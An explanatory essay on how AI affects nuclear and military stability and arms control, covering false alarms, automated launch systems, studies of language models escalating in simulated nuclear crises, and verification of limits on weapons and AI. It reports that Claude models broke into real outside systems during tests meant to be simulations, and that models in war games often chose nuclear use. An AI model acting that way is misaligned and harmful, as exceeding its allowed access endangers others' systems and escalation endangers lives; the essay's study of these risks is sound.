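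Having time to check an alarm would solve most of this problem. If A has a second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms only 1% of false alarms, the rate of mistaken wars falls to one in a million days. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer displayed a warning of an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not pass the warning on to his superiors. An officer with less time, or more faith in the computer, might have done so.

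Training software to judge whether a crisis could lead to a first strike is hard because there are hardly any data on nuclear war. The Soviet Union once used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviets gave it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and that its bias contributed to a scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

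Some strategists think automation could make leaders less hasty. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Leaders who trust such a system to ensure retaliation even if they are killed don't need to launch on an uncertain warning. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need a similar system because new missiles leave so little time to respond.

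This argument is reasonable for a system that waits for actual explosions and still leaves the last step to a person, but much weaker for one that launches on a warning or when a rival crosses a certain threshold. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments tested this more aggressive kind of threat, which they compare to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The British public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but members of Parliament did not.

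Public fear of an accident doesn't necessarily weaken the threat, because this kind of threat works by making people afraid that events will get out of control. But if the rival installs its own system at the same time, neither state can back down. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, wars start this way, when two states make commitments they can't take back, and a survey about one country's threat can't measure that danger.

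Hackers could also get into these systems. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Many of those who knew of a flaw in the enemy's nuclear command network chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

A state that finds an intruder in its command network has to guess what the intruder wants, possibly in very little time. The intrusion may not be part of a hostile plan. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. If an AI model broke into a military network in the same way during a crisis, the victim could easily mistake it for the first step of an attack.

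Smaller wars may become more dangerous for a similar reason. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note that no Cold War proxy conflict became a war between the superpowers. They credit direct communication, well-understood nuclear limits, the distance between the superpowers and the forces they backed, and the hours leaders had to decide. They expect AI to shorten that time, and autonomous weapons to make it harder for a great power to deny involvement or restrain its allies. They judge the direction of these effects but don't estimate their size.

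### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have started to test how AI models behave when they have to make these decisions themselves. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, for 14 days. Each day the model chose from 27 actions for each nation, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now so old that the study is mainly of historical interest.

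In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the rules sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

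The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened all-out nuclear attack in 76%. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. In one of these, the model had just described its strikes as "strictly limited". This may be the most useful result for crisis planning, because if a leader escalates to just short of all-out war, a single mistake can start one.

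Deadlines had a large effect too. GPT-5.2 was very cautious in games without a deadline and lost them all, but in games with one it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. Payne therefore argues that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the change.

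The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, and a big enough lead won the game. Making a concession moved a model towards defeat, even though in a real crisis one might save a city. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about what a model would advise a real president to do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a much simpler test on a much larger scale. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They asked each of eight models every question five times.

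For escalation, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% from the Chinese model GLM, the highest. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

Payne's 95% is the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used, while the figure of less than 2% is a share of individual decisions. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and models.

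Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once won't see this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

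The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may come from bias, or it may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. When advising China, for instance, some models mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

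None of these studies shows what a government would do. No nuclear state lets a language model decide whether to launch, and human advisers can ask for more information, call an ally or propose a deal, none of which the multiple-choice test allowed. The benchmark also has no human answers to compare with the models'. Jensen and colleagues do cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

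A better experiment would compare the decisions that teams of experienced officials make in the same crisis with and without a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend this kind of research. In the meantime, a defence ministry can at least ask its own system the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and show commanders how often the answer changes.

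## Choosing limits that both sides could keep

A defence ministry can test its own software on its own initiative, but a limit on weapons helps only if the rival also keeps to it. Both sides often have reason to want such a limit. In the earlier arms contest, A and B each spent 25 and had even odds, just as they would have if each had spent 10. An agreement to spend less lasts only if neither side can gain more by cheating before the other finds out than it would lose when the agreement ends.

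### What a limit needs in order to hold

Suppose the disputed strip yields 100 a year, and A and B compete for each year's yield under Tullock's formula. Without a deal, each spends 25 a year and keeps 25 on average. If they agree to spend no more than 10 each, each keeps 40 on average. If A secretly spends 21.6, its best response to B's 10, it wins 68% of the time and keeps 46.8 on average, which is 6.8 a year more than it would keep by complying.

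The example needs several more assumptions. Luck matters enough that losing one year doesn't prove to B that A cheated. B has a fixed chance of detecting the cheating at the end of each year, and never accuses A wrongly. Once B detects it, the deal ends for good and both sides go back to spending 25. Each side values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year.

Ending the deal would cost A 15 a year from next year on, which is worth 135 today. The limit holds if

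gain from a year's cheating ≤ chance of detection × loss when the deal ends

so B needs only a 5% chance of catching A each year (6.8/135).

| Agreed limit on yearly spending | Gain from a year's cheating | Loss when the deal ends | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 225 | 22% |
| 5 | 15.3 | 180 | 8% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 135 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 45 | 1% |

Complete disarmament saves the most money but needs the closest watching, because a few hidden weapons would beat an unarmed neighbour.

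These chances are low because A and B care a lot about the future. If A's leader expects to leave office soon and values next year only half as much as this one, the limit of 10 holds only if B has at least a 45% chance of catching A. Disarmament then fails even if B is certain to catch A, because A gains 50 from a year of cheating and loses only 25 when the deal ends.

AI could also make cheating much more rewarding. Suppose a secret project would win A the whole strip for good unless B detected and stopped it within a year. Leaving aside the project's cost, B would need an 80% chance of detecting it to deter A. An agreement that could survive ordinary cheating might therefore fail if either side believed a decisive breakthrough was possible.

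### Why inspections can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) derive a similar condition for a state that might arm in secret while another watches. The faster its secret programme could succeed, and the more the new weapons would change the balance, the closer the monitoring has to be. Only one side can arm in the main model, but they show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both can.

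They also find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state could watch closely enough to notice any violation immediately, and would then be no worse off than without a deal. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough inspection to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

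In the earlier deterrence example, a state holding half the strip would attack if it thought its chance of winning was above 65%. Suppose that state starts with even odds, and each 10-point increase in the chance of detection also raises its chance of winning by 2 points when it inspects the other side. Inspections can then reach a 75% chance of detection before they make an attack worthwhile. That is more than enough for the spending limit but too little for the secret project, which needed 80%. If better-designed inspections raised the chance of winning by only 1 point instead of 2, both agreements could hold.

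In Iraq, this went badly wrong. According to Coe and Vaynman, the country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't examine one without learning about the other. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

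Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit large warships, in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles, is the best example of designing inspections that both sides could accept. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Its later proposal opened only one production plant to intrusive inspection, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

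Secrecy was probably a real obstacle. Governments may cite it as an excuse for refusing a deal they never wanted, but much of Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from internal documents, where officials had less reason to make excuses.

### When military and civilian versions look alike

A weapon is harder to limit if it resembles something that civilians use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by whether outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier for the inspected country, because an inspector who examines one drone factory may learn about many other products and weapons.

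| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version looks different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships, tanks: possible with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military version looks the same** | Nuclear material: possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft: worst prospects |

Long-range missiles moved between groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, since satellite pictures are of little use if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

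The bottom-right group has only five cases. Its one major agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong in this group too, and suggest that governments limit what states do with it instead of what they own. The disadvantage of limiting use is that a rival can respond only after the harm is done.

### Applying this to AI models

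In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies the same approach to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey looks for the point in a model's development at which an outsider could tell a military purpose from a civilian one. This is hardest to do from the algorithms and almost as hard from the data. It is somewhat easier from the computing power, and easiest from the weapon that carries the software.

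Because adapting a model costs little, a civilian model can quickly become a military one. Hickey wrote in 2024 that armed forces had hardly begun to use foundation models. Since then, the Pentagon's Maven system has run on Claude, which companies also use for ordinary office work, so military and civilian uses have become even harder to separate.

Hickey uses the INF Treaty to argue for limits on weapons rather than on AI models. Inspectors could count missiles, read their serial numbers and watch workers destroy them. If inspectors opened a missile and examined its software, the owner could install a different model the next day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Inspectors could distinguish the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from their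 warheads, but no physical measurement shows what an AI system will do.

Hickey works for OpenAI, which would presumably prefer limits on missiles to limits on its models. The argument is still sound because it depends on what inspectors can see.

Large data centres are the most visible part of AI development. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any very large training run in advance. Satellites can find the buildings and their power supplies, operators could hand over records, and chips might use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the training method. These checks would show that a company had trained a large model, but not whether an army planned to use it to choose targets. They would also miss the cheap adaptation of existing models.

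Small drones are much harder to count than launchers and large unmanned aircraft, because Ukraine alone uses thousands a day and many are close copies of civilian models.

### Limiting what AI needs

If AI is of little use without missiles, a limit on missiles also limits what AI can add. In the formula for military strength, the size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace conventional forces. Suppose each side's AI becomes ten times better, and a treaty then halves both sides' conventional forces.

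| Elasticity | Strength before AI | With AI, no treaty | With AI and half the conventional force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The treaty cancels the whole gain from AI at an elasticity of 0.5, without anyone inspecting a computer, but has little effect at an elasticity of 2. Treaties on visible weapons should therefore work best for tasks such as destroying hardened targets, where software can't replace the missile, and worst for cyber attacks, which need no missile.

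The main objection is that both sides can improve their software after signing, which makes the permitted forces stronger without adding missiles. This could be especially dangerous for nuclear forces. If a treaty allows side B 20 launchers, and better tracking raises side A's chance of destroying each one from 50% to 90%, A's chance of destroying all 20 rises from about one in a million to about 12%, assuming the losses are independent.

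A treaty could allow for improvements in software by permitting more launchers than each side needs today, or by limiting the accurate missiles within range of them. If one side has ten such missiles with one warhead each, it can't destroy 20 scattered launchers with them, however good its software is. The treaty would also need regular reviews, because nobody can predict how much the software will improve over ten years.

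### What governments have agreed so far

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account of their meeting quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The wording covers the decision to launch but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president who approved every recommendation from that software would still comply.

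Outsiders can't check a promise not to use an automatic launch system, but governments may keep it anyway because they gain little by breaking it secretly. A secret system deters nobody, although a government might still want one as insurance against losing its leaders.

China said in its account of Xi's September 2026 visit to the White House that "AI must be kept under human control", which is much broader than the 2024 wording. In its own account, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement and don't limit what either country can build. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

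In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a meeting in Shenzhen would take the dialogue further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a fuller version of the same story reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

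Talks on autonomous weapons have involved many more countries. At the end of a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

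The United States preferred voluntary norms on autonomous weapons to a binding treaty. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaign group counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it.

The wording grew weaker during the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the final mandate to "elaborate" an instrument fits this account.

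Even if an agreement were binding, violations would be hard to detect. In many drones, autonomy is a software setting, so an investigator examining the wreckage may not be able to tell whether a person chose the target.

### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options by how many of the earlier problems each could reduce, allowing for whether states would keep to it.

| Rank | Option | Problems it addresses | Main weakness |
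|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerical limits on missiles, launchers and large drones | Arms spending, large shifts in power, first strikes | Better software strengthens permitted weapons |
| 2 | Rules of conduct | Provocations and escalation in a crisis | Rivals see a violation only afterwards |
| 3 | Notice of weapons tests and large training runs | Surprise and wrong estimates of strength | May reveal a lead that frightens the rival |
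| 4 | Hotlines | False alarms and accidents | Leave the incentives to arm or attack unchanged |
| 5 | General bans on military AI | Nearly all of them, if states complied | Nobody could verify compliance |

The order would be very different if it were based on how soon governments could agree. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Vaynman and Volpe thought in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States. Numerical limits may therefore be years away, but Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up an incident channel.

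That channel could be useful if an AI model broke into a military network by mistake, as Claude did with outside systems during tests. A government has little reason to stay silent about a real accident that its rival might take for an attack. The rival might not believe the explanation, though, since a deliberate attacker would give the same one.

Some rules of conduct are much easier for a rival to check than others. A rule that keeps armed drones 50 kilometres from a border is easy to monitor by radar. A rule against breaking into nuclear command networks would protect against a greater danger, but the victim might never find the intruder, and the intruder could gain a lot from staying hidden.

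Advance notice helps most when a rival overestimates what the other side is building. When the rival is right to expect a large shift in power, notice confirms its fears and gives it a deadline for acting. Promises of restraint are also hard to make believable in that case. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead would have no reason to give notice. A lead of several months, like the current American one, makes an agreement to give notice more plausible.

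A general ban would probably fail first where autonomy is most useful, such as under heavy jamming. An army at war would gain a great deal by switching the software on, and its enemy would find it very hard to prove that it had done so.
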